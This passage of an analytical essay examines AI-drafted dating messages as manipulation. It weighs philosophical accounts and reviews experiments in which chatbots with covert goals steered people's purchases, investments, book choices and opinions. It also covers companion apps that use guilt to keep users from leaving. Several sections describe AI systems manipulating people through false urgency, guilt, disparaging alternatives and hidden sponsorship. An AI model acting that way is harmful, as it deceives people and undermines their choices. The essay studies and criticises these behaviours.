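Suppose the system drafts the message with the targeted deadline. Rob confirms the closing date and sends the message. He is sincere, and he doesn't know why the system mentioned Sunday. Susser and colleagues think an influence is manipulative only if someone intends it to be hidden. Rob didn't intend to hide anything, and the system may not have intentions in the way a person does. Nadia could then be subject to a carefully targeted influence that nobody intended.

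The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several ways to answer whether a machine without intent can manipulate. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that machines can manipulate, or say that they manipulate only in a looser sense. On Klenk's account, a lack of concern for people's reasons is enough for manipulation. One could also trace the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

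Human manipulators don't always have clear intentions either. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents. Manne thinks Joan can be manipulating them without consciously meaning to.

Carroll and colleagues study AI systems that manipulate without their designers intending it, and they describe such behaviour along four dimensions.

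- *Incentives*. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its score in training. A dating agent scored on acceptances has an incentive to change Nadia's state of mind, although a system may never learn to act on an incentive.
- *Intent*. A system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. Carroll and colleagues make no claim about consciousness here.
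- *Covertness*. This is how unaware people are of the way a system is trying to change them. Nadia may not know why the system chose a line, how its developer trained it, or that Rob used a system at all. Carroll and colleagues find it unclear which of these should count.
- *Harm*. To measure harm, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Compared with no message, even the false deadline might leave Nadia better off, because she sees a good exhibition. Compared with an honest invitation, it costs her the chance to pick a weekend that suits her better.

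Carroll and colleagues discuss a promising way to test for intent, from Kenton and colleagues, which is to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. Rob could try this by telling his system that Nadia never reacts to deadlines. If the line about Sunday disappears, it was probably there for its effect on her, but if it stays, it may be there because she needs the date. He should repeat the test several times, because a language model's wording varies anyway. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes the related point that intent separates a systematic pattern of manipulation from something that happens by chance.

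Carroll and colleagues insist that talking about a system's intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. The developer of Rob's system decides what raises its score and whether it may use predictions about Nadia's weaknesses. Rob usually can't see those decisions, so blaming him for all their effects would be unfair.

But he chose the goal, and he sends the message. The first time he forwards a targeted deadline, he has made an honest mistake. If he then learns that the app picks whatever is most likely to get a yes and keeps sending its drafts without checking them, he is reckless in the sense Baron describes. Letting the system write to Nadia by itself doesn't excuse him either, because he chose to give up the chance to check.

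### Harm in the process and in the outcome

Suppose the false deadline works, Nadia goes to the exhibition, and they both have a lovely evening. She may seem to have nothing to complain about.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *process harm* from *outcome harm*. Process harm occurs whenever a system tries to subvert someone's ability to reason and decide, even if the attempt fails or leaves the person no worse off. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does, and the change is bad for them. The paper's experiments use the frequency of manipulative cues as a stand-in for process harm.

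An honest process can also end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Similarly, Rob could describe the exhibition honestly and Nadia could still have a miserable time.

The distinction greatly affects how many people a message harms. In the earlier example, 41 of every 100 people who received the false deadline said yes, 11 of them only because of the lie. Some of those 11 will enjoy the date, but all 100 received a lie about something they were trying to decide.

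Susser and colleagues would also count many of the 30 who would have gone anyway as manipulated, as long as the deadline affected how they decided. They would hesitate to say this of people who ignored the deadline, because in their view a manipulator has to succeed in influencing the decision, but sending the message would still be a manipulative practice.

Susser and colleagues think how a decision is made matters because people want to make their own choices, even when someone else would choose better. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to pick the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do a better job. Most people presumably care more about choosing whom they date than about choosing their furniture.

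The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that autonomy explains little of what is wrong with manipulation. She says manipulators usually leave their targets to make their own choices, and that manipulation is common and often harmless. Her main example is romance, where people flirt, hide their nerves and pretend not to have checked their phones. She thinks romance may even require a good deal of manipulation.

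The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the reply that false information makes it harder for people to achieve the aims they have chosen. If Nadia wants to see the exhibition on a free weekend, the false deadline makes that harder. Another reply is that the kinds of manipulation people would agree to aren't wrong. Nadia probably expects Rob to be on his best behaviour, and she can allow for that because she is likely to be doing the same. She may not expect a system to be testing which of her weaknesses will get her to answer.

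Many philosophers think manipulation always counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh it. The encyclopedia's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A pleasant evening matters far less than finding a bomb, and Rob couldn't have known beforehand that the evening would be pleasant. He could also have sent the honest invitation. If Nadia later laughs about the false deadline, that may settle things between them, but she would be laughing partly because Rob was lucky that the evening went well.

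### Questions to ask about a draft

Before sending a message, Rob could ask himself a few questions.

1. Is it true, and will it leave her with a true picture? "It closes on Sunday" fails if the exhibition is about to move somewhere more convenient for her.
2. Would it still work if she knew why it was there? "I mentioned Sunday because that's when it closes" does no damage to the honest deadline. "I mentioned Sunday because my app thinks you can't bear to miss things" would probably ruin the targeted one. But an appeal to guilt can survive being disclosed, since Nadia may already know what Rob is doing and give in anyway.
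3. Can she say no without being punished for it? If refusing means that she has hurt him, or that he will sulk, the message is putting pressure on her even if every word is sincere.
4. Would this line be there if it had no special effect on her? Rob can ask for several new drafts after removing any information about how she reacts. This is a better check than asking the system to explain itself.
5. Would he be happy for her to sleep on it, or show it to a friend? A real deadline may leave little time for that, but if Rob writes on Tuesday about an exhibition that closes on Sunday, she has until the weekend to decide.

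## What experiments on people have found

The main experiments on AI manipulation, like most research on AI persuasion, study attempts to influence the person talking to the chatbot. But they still test whether a system with its own aim changes what people choose, and some test whether manipulative tactics cause the change.

### Whether a covert goal changes choices

Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people advice from a chatbot. Half considered three purchases: a fitness tracker, weight-loss pills and clothes from an online shop. The other half considered three emotional problems, including a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one suitable option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, an overpriced one, and a cheap one with an expensive subscription. Participants rated the options out of ten, discussed them with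 the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

The researchers built three agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed the first to help. They gave the second a *covert goal*, an aim it pursued without telling the participant. They told it that it would earn 100 points if the participant chose one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and nothing for the suitable one. The third had the same goal and a list of eleven psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants made a harmful shift, either from the suitable option to a harmful one or from one harmful option to another.

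| Decision | Helpful agent | Covert goal | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

In the abstract of the first version, posted in February 2025, Sabour and colleagues give different figures for purchases, 62.3% with the covert goal and 35.8% with the helpful agent. These match whole numbers of answers (71 of 114 and 43 of 120, where the results section implies 70 and 34), so the abstract may reflect another way of classifying the same answers. The detailed tables support the results section. The covert goal had a large effect by either count, adding 33 percentage points in the results section and 26 in the abstract.

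Some of that gap comes from good advice that people with the manipulative agents didn't get. With the helpful agent, 31.7% of answers about purchases moved towards the suitable option, compared with 5.3% when the agent had a covert goal. Because every participant talked to an agent, the experiment can't separate the harm the manipulative agents did from the help they withheld.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, could separate the two because some participants got no advice. People first decided how much to invest each period, then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same imaginary index but charged different fees. For any amount invested, one provider was *dominated*, meaning it left the investor with less money whatever the market did.

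Suppose provider A charges $1 per purchase and keeps 3% of the final value, while provider B charges $4 and keeps 1%. For someone who invests $100 each time, A is better, because (100 − 1) × 0.97 is about 96 and (100 − 4) × 0.99 is about 95. For someone who invests $300, B is better, because it leaves about 293 and A leaves about 290. The market multiplies both results by the same amount, so it can't change which is larger. The right choice therefore doesn't depend on taste, but it's easy to get wrong.

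A chatbot that promoted the better provider raised the share of people who chose that provider by 23.6 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse provider lowered that share by 29.3 points compared with no advice.

In one version, another participant played the investor's bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the provider that the chatbot promoted. The chatbot was serving one person's interest while talking to another, as Rob's system would. The investors knew that the bank had an interest in their choice, but the chatbot influenced them about as much as before. Investors chose the promoted provider more often with the chatbot than with human amateurs working for a commission, by 9.9 percentage points when it was the better provider and 13.6 when it was the worse one. People who said they worked as financial advisers did better than the amateurs but not as well as the chatbot.

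But those investors wanted help with a difficult calculation. Nadia hasn't asked anyone whether she should see Rob, and she knows more about her own plans and tastes than his system does.

In an experiment closer to ordinary shopping, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some readers used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading AI models. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader with no preference would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards, they asked readers whether the system had favoured any books, and which ones. Anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero for accuracy.

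| How readers chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them unnoticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatting alone had little effect, but instructing the chatbot to promote certain books had a large one. The five models didn't differ significantly. Chatbots that tried to hide the promotion persuaded fewer people.

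The share of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels and the warning, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Given the published margins of error, the true change could be anywhere between a fall of about 12 points and a rise of about one. The readers who saw labels also took part in a separate study, a few weeks after those who didn't. So labels may help somewhat. But in both experiments, most of the influence remained when people knew that somebody had an interest in their choice, so the influence doesn't seem to depend on keeping the goal secret.

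The readers probably lost less than the investors. The chatbot's sponsored books came from the five closest matches to each search, so many people who followed its advice would still have got a book they liked.

### Whether manipulative cues cause the change

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the list of tactics made no clear difference. It included urgency, guilt trips and *gaslighting* (making people doubt their own judgement), with an example of each. However, the experiment is a poor test of whether a goal is enough without the tactics.

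One problem is that the study was small. It had only 114 answers about purchases for each manipulative agent, so the tactics could have done anything from cutting harmful shifts by about 14 percentage points to raising them by about 11. Even that range is too narrow, because each person gave three answers, which were probably related.

The agent without the list also had many tactics available. Its instructions were to consider each person's beliefs, emotions and personality, including the weaknesses that go with that personality, before replying. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about how people manipulate each other, so the list may have added little.

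When the third agent did use the list, it mostly chose pleasant tactics. It tried to create happy associations with the harmful option in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems. It used urgency in 3% and 0.3% of these replies, respectively, and guilt in 2.4% and 5.1%. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether a false deadline works.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared goals and tactics in a much larger study, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy (such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments), divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or compared two invented health supplements. All of them rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after learning more.

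About a third of the participants learned by turning over cards with short arguments that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of arguing for one side. For half of them, the model had instructions to use *manipulative cues*, identifiable tactics such as an appeal to guilt. For the other half, it had only the goal and instructions not to invent facts or deceive. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison shows the effect of a one-sided conversation beyond that of one-sided reading.

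The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning a group of people
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the target
- casting doubt on the target's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Only the last two closely match the biases that marketers use. Loss frames, anchors and defaults aren't on the list, so a model could use all three and still score zero.

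*Propensity* is how often a model uses cues, measured by counting them, and *efficacy* is how far its messages change what people believe or do. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue when its instructions asked for cues, and 8.8% did when its instructions didn't, so a goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation. The researchers reported cue rates only for policy because they had checked the counting software only on those conversations.

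Even there, the counts are rough. The software was another language model, and its labels matched those of experts about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, its labels matched those of ordinary people only 57% of the time. People often disagreed with one another about these cases too, since it's hard to say where a mention of a real danger becomes an appeal to fear.

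The next table shows how many people switched sides, among those who at first opposed the side that the cards or the model favoured. The percentages come from the study's published counts.

| Task | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and requested cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model used cues more than three times as often when asked to, but the number of people who switched hardly changed, and the small difference wasn't statistically significant. Since the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, this is fairly good evidence that the cues did little to persuade people on policy.

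Asking for cues seems to have mattered more in the health task. With only a covert goal, the model was no better than the cards at making people switch, and worse at strengthening opinions they already held. Once its instructions asked for cues, it was better than the cards at making people switch, but not at strengthening opinions. But the request may have changed more than the number of cues, and the study has no cue counts for the health task. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, particularly when it had only the goal. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also harder to beat, since they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

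The effect of a conversation therefore depends heavily on its subject, and it also depends on where people live. Indian participants differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were less likely to become more certain about a policy or a supplement, but more likely to act on their view. An average over all three countries would be a poor guide to how Nadia would respond, even if she were choosing a supplement.

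Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues appeared in conversations that changed people's beliefs. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those in which the model maligned a group or cast doubt on people's sources were more likely to change them. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

The researchers didn't assign the cues at random, and a model may try guilt when somebody is already resisting. Guilt would then be associated with failure even if it helped a little, just as people who take cough medicine cough more than people who don't. So this result isn't enough to tell Rob that guilt backfires, but it doesn't give him a reason to use guilt either.

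### Facts and omissions

AI systems can also persuade people with facts instead of psychological tactics. In the British political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of factual claims affected persuasion much more than an instruction to fabricate did. Akbulut and colleagues cite a similar finding by Lin and colleagues that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by giving them relevant facts and evidence.

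The book experiment is less reassuring. Salvi and colleagues classified the strategies the chatbots used when told to promote sponsored books. The chatbots praised those books with superlatives almost every time, but rarely made outright false claims. The rate of false claims differed by only three percentage points between sponsored and other books.

Much of the persuasion seems to have come from making the other books look worse. The strategy most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book was adding warnings and reservations about the alternatives, followed by describing the alternatives flatly. If a chatbot always did one of these to the other books and never to the sponsored ones, the estimated chance of a sponsored choice was about 21 percentage points higher for the warnings and 19 for the flat descriptions. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer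 than those of other books. Their language was also slightly less analytical, although one would expect it to be more analytical if the chatbot were persuading people with evidence.

The chatbots chose which strategies to use, so the associations don't prove that the strategies caused readers' choices. A reader who already liked a sponsored book might have led the chatbot to say more about it. The chatbots that tried not to be noticed described the other books more fairly and were less persuasive. Differences in the use of these strategies statistically accounted for 57% of the difference in persuasiveness.

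Rob's system could do the same to Nadia by describing the exhibition in three lively sentences and then adding "or you could just stay in, I suppose".

There are also far more facts to cite about politics than about a date. A chatbot arguing about taxes can keep finding new figures for an hour, but Rob's system may have only three facts about Friday. Once it has used them, it can stop, repeat itself, or try something other than facts. A result from politics could therefore overstate how much honest information would help Rob.

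A system can also slant information without any goal. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The researchers attribute this to positive framing that the model introduced in the summary. If Rob asks for a summary of a mixed review to send to Nadia, he could mislead her without knowing it.

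Greubel and colleagues examined why their chatbot was more persuasive than human advisers. Both made similar arguments, recommended a provider about equally often and sent similar numbers of messages, though the chatbot's messages were longer. These differences explained little of the chatbot's advantage. Scores for how persuasive each conversation looked explained much more, but GPT-5 mini gave the scores and had also written the chatbot's side, so the scores may be biased toward its own style. Even if the scores are fair, they mostly leave open why the chatbot's arguments were more persuasive.

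### Whether personalisation helps

Personalisation means fitting a message to what a system knows or infers about the target. Findings conflict on how much more persuasive this makes the message. Akbulut and colleagues summarise the two best-known results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz and colleagues, 2024) found that AI messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than AI messages that weren't. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation had only small effects. Their study was by far the larger, covering 19 models and more than 700 political issues, according to the AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on it.

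Akbulut and colleagues think that part of the disagreement comes from teams defining personalisation differently. The comparison group probably matters too. A single message that isn't personalised is the same for everybody, so there is a lot of room to improve it. A chatbot responds to what people type, even if it has no other data about them. If someone says they're worried about the cost of a policy, the chatbot can address that, and also knowing their personality score may add little.

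In the book experiment, the chatbots personalised their descriptions of sponsored books much more than those of other books. The gap was 65 percentage points, or 33 when the chatbots were trying not to be noticed. Personalisation was also the only form of praise significantly associated with sponsored choices, at about 12 points. This kind of personalisation doesn't require a psychological profile, because a reader who asks for something short and funny has told the chatbot what to mention.

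Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, discuss a related method, fitting an explanation to the criteria a person uses to decide. They warn that this can steer people, especially when the explanation is plausible but wrong. If Nadia mainly cares about getting home by ten, a system that knows this could stress that the concert is short, which would be useful to her if true but would also be very persuasive if false.

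The experiment by Sabour and colleagues can't show whether psychological profiling helped the manipulative agents. They could see each person's scores on a ten-item personality test, but so could the helpful agent, and nobody talked to a manipulative agent that didn't have the scores.

The researchers also tested whether some kinds of people were easier to steer. None of the five personality traits significantly predicted harmful shifts. Only two of the other characteristics gave significant results: lower self-esteem went with more harmful shifts in purchases, and a greater sense of obligation to others went with better choices about emotional problems. But the two analyses tested 27 characteristics each, and with 54 tests at the usual threshold, two or three significant results would be expected by chance. A third characteristic was significant in the February 2025 version of the paper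 but not in the later one. These results are too fragile to use for building a persuasion profile.

For Rob, the most useful personalisation may also be the most innocent, such as suggesting the Thai restaurant that Nadia mentioned.

### Whether changed minds lead to action

People can move a slider on a screen without meaning much by it, so Akbulut and colleagues gave each person two further choices to test whether they would act. In the policy task, participants could sign a petition and could donate some of their bonus to a campaign group. The bonus was $3, £3 or 180 rupees, depending on the country. Participants learned only afterwards that the group didn't exist.

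After the investment task, participants could ask to speak to a financial adviser and could put a small extra bonus into the strategy they had chosen. After the health task, they could ask to speak to a health adviser and could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The percentages in the table again come from the published counts.

| Action | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and requested cues |
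|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Donate to a campaign | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Ask for a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Invest the extra bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Ask for a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Pay for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Every figure is higher with the AI than with the cards, but only the increases for the petition and the investment were statistically significant, though the increase for the donation was close. If the true effect on donations is about 2.5 points, it would make little difference to Rob but would matter to a charity with a million readers.

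The researchers offered people the petition that matched their final opinion, and counted a signature only if it supported the side that the cards or the model had argued for. The count could therefore rise because people switched to that side, even if the model had made nobody more willing to sign petitions.

A rough calculation suggests that the model got more signatures mainly by changing opinions. It assumes that everyone who began on the favoured side or in the middle ended up on the favoured side. About 69% of the people who read cards would then have ended up on that side, and just under half of those signed. In the two AI groups, about 77% would have ended up on that side. If those people had signed at the same rate as their counterparts who read cards, between 37% and 38% of the AI groups would have signed, which accounts for more than half of the increase. People with the new opinion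 seem to have acted on it about as often as anyone else who held it.

Investing required less sacrifice than donating. A donor ended up with less money, while an American who invested the extra dollar could end up with $2, $1 or 50 cents, depending on how the strategy performed. Many people would take that chance without any persuasion, and about half of the card readers did.

Persuasion may change opinions more than behaviour. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about the AI Security Institute's trials with nearly 100,000 people, reports that the most capable models increased persuasion by 12 to 16 percentage points. This isn't directly comparable with the share of people who sign something, so a user shouldn't expect 12 more people in every hundred to accept an invitation to a date.

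Salvi and colleagues also tested commitment by letting people keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, since people would otherwise have given up the books that a chatbot had pushed on them.

That seems too strong, because the books cost $7.40 on average and most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book. The choice shows that readers valued the promoted books about as much as other books, and valued neither highly. They also rated the chatbots as more pleasant than the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

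The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. In the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by a similar amount among readers who had seen the labels all along. Among people who had used the search page, the share changed by about one point, which wasn't statistically significant. Most people who had kept their book chose to keep it again, but some minded having been steered.

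If Nadia says yes by text, that is more like signing a petition than giving up money, because she has to do almost nothing until Friday. Turning up will take an evening, and none of these experiments followed people for long enough to see whether they kept a promise like that. If she finds out before then that a machine chose the words for their effect on her, she may react more strongly than someone who finds out that a novel was sponsored, since the novel's author hadn't pretended to be writing to that reader personally.

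### Testing one bias on one person

In most of these experiments, researchers gave a model a goal and let it decide how to pursue it. This is realistic, but a single reply might praise one option, leave out a drawback of another and hint that time is short. If the person then changes their mind, researchers can't tell which tactic was responsible. The UC San Diego experiment concentrates on one bias, positive framing, but a summary may also differ from the original review in length and detail, so framing may not be the only cause of any effect.

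The experiments also didn't match tactics to people's measured weaknesses. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their attitudes to financial risk, but didn't estimate their loss-aversion coefficients and then give loss frames to the most loss-averse. Sabour and colleagues gave their agents participants' personality scores, which are a poor substitute for measuring how a particular bias affects each person.

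Such an experiment would be possible, but it would have to be very large. Suppose a loss frame makes loss-averse people five percentage points more likely to accept an invitation and loss-tolerant people five points less likely. Half of the population is in each group, and about half of all invitations succeed. The researchers would measure everyone's lambda, sort them into two groups, and randomly send each person a loss frame or a gain frame. The result they care about is the difference between the frame's effects in the two groups, which is ten points. For the usual 80% chance of detecting it, each of the four combinations needs about

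(1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.10² = 784 people

or a little over 3,100 in total.

That assumes they can measure lambda perfectly. If all the instability that Chapman and colleagues found (a correlation of 0.38) is measurement error, one measurement would put about 71% of people in the correct group. The other 29% would partly cancel out the effect, shrinking the difference from ten points to about four. The experiment would then need about 17,500 people, considerably more than took part in the whole DeepMind study. With only a few hundred participants, a null result would be very weak evidence that there is no effect, and a strikingly large effect would be suspect.

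A test of Rob's case would also need a third person. The bank version of Greubel and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because the chatbot's success earned money for another participant. But that participant hadn't asked for its help or told it anything about the investor, and the investor knew that a chatbot was giving the advice. Akbulut and colleagues say they didn't assess AI as a tool for one person to manipulate another, and they list romance among the subjects that still need study.

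A more realistic experiment could recruit pairs of people who already know each other. One would ask the other for a real but harmless favour, using either their own words or a message from an AI system. The researchers could vary whether the system only advises or also writes the message, and whether the recipient knows the system is involved. They would have to count how many recipients agreed and ask them afterwards whether they were glad they had. They would also have to tell the recipients about the experiment, which might strain some of the friendships.

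## Dating assistants, AI companions and romance fraud

Companies already sell AI help with dating, so Rob doesn't have to build his own persuasion system. In public, these companies mostly describe their features and plans, and say much less about what happens to the people who receive the messages.

### What dating products do

Some products, such as Rizz, work outside the dating apps. A user uploads a screenshot of a chat and gets suggestions for what to write next. General chatbots can do this too, and a few people in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed rely on them heavily. A screenshot also gives the system Nadia's messages, where it would look for her weaknesses.

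Much of the help inside dating apps goes into profiles. *Dating Apps Need to Learn How Consent Works* lists tools that choose profile pictures on Tinder, help people answer Hinge's prompts, and remove an ex from photos on OKCupid. Nadia would see the same profile as everyone else, so a better photo of Rob works more like an advertisement than a message written for her. Bumble's AI Icebreakers are closer to Rob's request because they help start a conversation.

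Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, told its shareholders that it was exploring AI that would suggest dates based on shared interests once two people were ready to meet. According to the BBC's *AI in dating apps 'a threat to authentic intimacy'*, the company also expected AI to improve conversations and help people carry on several at once. Match Group said that it didn't use bots to chat with users, but that doesn't rule out AI that writes every message for a user to send.

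In the most ambitious plans, agents do the matchmaking. *Experts warn of an 'intimate authenticity crisis'* (McKeever and Brunning, 2025) describes an idea from Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, that people's AI "concierges" would date each other to find out who was compatible. It also reports that Grindr hoped to have an AI "wingman" running by 2027. The Fledge.Love survey also tested mock-ups, so the public evidence about agents mostly concerns products that companies intend to build.

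Companies' launches and announcements of these tools are well documented, but the claims about the tools' effects are marketing. Wolfe Herd wants AI to "help create more healthy and equitable relationships", and Match Group wants to increase users' confidence, but neither offers measurements of these effects.

There is no public evidence that any dating product profiles a match's biases, such as how loss-averse they are or whether guilt works on them. This is only weak evidence that nobody has built such a feature, because a company would have little reason to advertise it. Dating platforms hold plenty of intimate data and already use some of it to train AI tools. But one match is unlikely to answer enough messages for a product to build a reliable profile of what persuades them.

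### Who might benefit

The best argument for dating assistants is that they could help people who find dating hard for reasons that have little to do with what they'd be like as partners. A shy person may spend an hour on a message and then delete it. Someone with dyslexia may worry about spelling, and an autistic person may want a second opinion on whether "we should do this again sometime" is an invitation or a polite goodbye. Jimmy, one of Wan and Hwang's interviewees, felt this kind of help had worked for him.

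One man's account doesn't show how often this works, but help with reading hints could also benefit the target. For example, if an assistant tells Rob that Nadia's last three replies look like a no, she doesn't have to turn him down again.

Help with self-presentation may be less useful to the people who need it most. Sandra Wheatley, a social psychologist, told the BBC that people who lack confidence may already be in a fragile state of mind, and that AI gives them an enhanced version of themselves to live up to. Wheatley was giving her opinion, not reporting a study, but a first date could plausibly go worse for a shy man if his assistant had made him sound quick and funny than if he'd written plainly.

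Luke Brunning, a lecturer in applied ethics at the University of Leeds, has led an open letter that came out of a workshop on relationships between humans and AI. The letter was meant to point out the dangers of AI on dating platforms and say which uses are acceptable, because people looking for a partner can be easy to hurt. Nine people, including Brunning, had agreed to sign by January 2025, when Perez Vallejos (2025), in *Open Letter*, asked colleagues to add their names.

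Brunning also wrote to the leading apps to urge caution. He questions whether tools that write messages and edit photos help people become close, and he worries about people who don't normally use AI but find themselves among people who do. Nadia may be one of them. Match Group's reply to the BBC was about helping users present themselves well, and didn't address what the person reading the message would want. The case Brunning and his colleagues make rests more on ethical argument than on measured harm, and they aren't asking people to give up dating technology.

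### Why a yes may not mean interest

Even if Rob's assistant never lies or tries to make Nadia feel guilty, she might agree to a date she doesn't want because saying no is unpleasant.

People underestimate how hard it is to turn down an unsuitable date. The psychologist Samantha Joel and her colleagues offered participants dates with unsuitable people they hadn't met. Those who only imagined the situation were more likely to refuse than those who thought they might really meet the person, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds that rejecting unsuitable suitors is easier said than done* (2014). In the University of Toronto's *Rejecting suitors?*, Joel says this is because "we don't like to reject a person and make them feel bad".

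Nadia could therefore sincerely tell a friend that she'd turn Rob down, and then accept when he asks. For the same reason, a system trained on people's answers to imaginary invitations would predict too many refusals.

*Rejecting Unwanted Romantic Advances Is More Difficult Than Suitors Realize* (Bohns and DeVincent, 2018) reports two studies, one a survey of graduate students in science and engineering. People who had made unwanted advances underestimated how uncomfortable it was for the other person to refuse, and how much that discomfort affected the other person's behaviour, including at work.

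This weakens one of the main safeguards in Rob's case, his reading of each draft before he sends it. He can spot a lie about an exhibition, but he's likely to misjudge how hard his message is to refuse. Bohns thinks people should put more effort into finding out whether the other person is interested, or at least not completely uninterested, before they ask, though she doesn't conclude that they need to be certain of a yes.

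A system that counts only acceptances would favor messages that are awkward to refuse. Suppose a platform's assistant writes to 100 people, 40 of whom would like the date and accept whatever the wording. Of the other 60, 10 accept out of politeness if the message is easy to refuse, and 30 do if it makes refusing awkward.

| Message | Acceptances | Share who want the date |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to refuse | 50 | 80% |
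| Awkward to refuse | 70 | 57% |

The platform would record 40% more acceptances even though no more people wanted to go. A message that makes refusing awkward needn't contain anything false. "I've told everyone you're coming!" may be true, but it means Nadia would disappoint everyone by declining. "Fancy a coffee? No worries if not" makes it easier for her to say no.

Texting probably helps Nadia a little, since she can take her time or not answer at all. But she and Rob have friends in common, so she may see him again after turning him down. Some people, women more often than men, also have to consider whether the person they turn down will become angry or violent.

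Similar pressures may continue after the first date. Joel and Geoff MacDonald argue that people have a *progression bias*, a tendency to move relationships forward rather than end them. They attribute it to evolution and cultural norms (Western University, 2021). Our ancestors had fewer partners to choose from, so having one at all may have mattered more than finding an ideal match. The bias may help couples get through difficulties, but it may also keep people in relationships that don't suit them.

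The claim about ancestors is hard to test. Joel also acknowledged, according to PsyPost, that the data come largely from white, affluent Western people, and that courtship works very differently where families have more say. Progression bias may not always be a cognitive bias, either. If Nadia gives Rob a second chance after a dull first date, she may just think people are often nervous on first dates.

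If the tendency is real, though, a system could benefit from it without any information specific to Nadia. It would only need to persuade her to go on a first date, and her reluctance to end things might lead her to accept a second. A platform that scored its assistant on second dates would then still measure interest imperfectly, though better than one that counted first dates.

### Saying goodbye to an AI companion

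*AI companions* are chatbots that companies sell as friends or romantic partners, and their user is also the target of the persuasion. The company may earn more from subscriptions, purchases or advertising the longer the user stays, and people can find it awkward to leave even a machine.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps responded when a user said goodbye. They ran 200 short conversations with each app, using another AI model to write the user's messages. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers checked the reply for emotional manipulation.

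Flourish, a wellbeing app, never replied manipulatively. The other five apps did so in 374 of 1,000 conversations (37%), with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic, used in 13% of the five apps' replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About 8% of replies used guilt, such as "please don't leave, I need you", and about 6% appealed to fear of missing out.

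No real user wrote these messages, although the abstract describes them as "real farewells". Real users often leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of genuine conversations, between 12% and 23% contained a goodbye, although people said goodbye much more often in long conversations.

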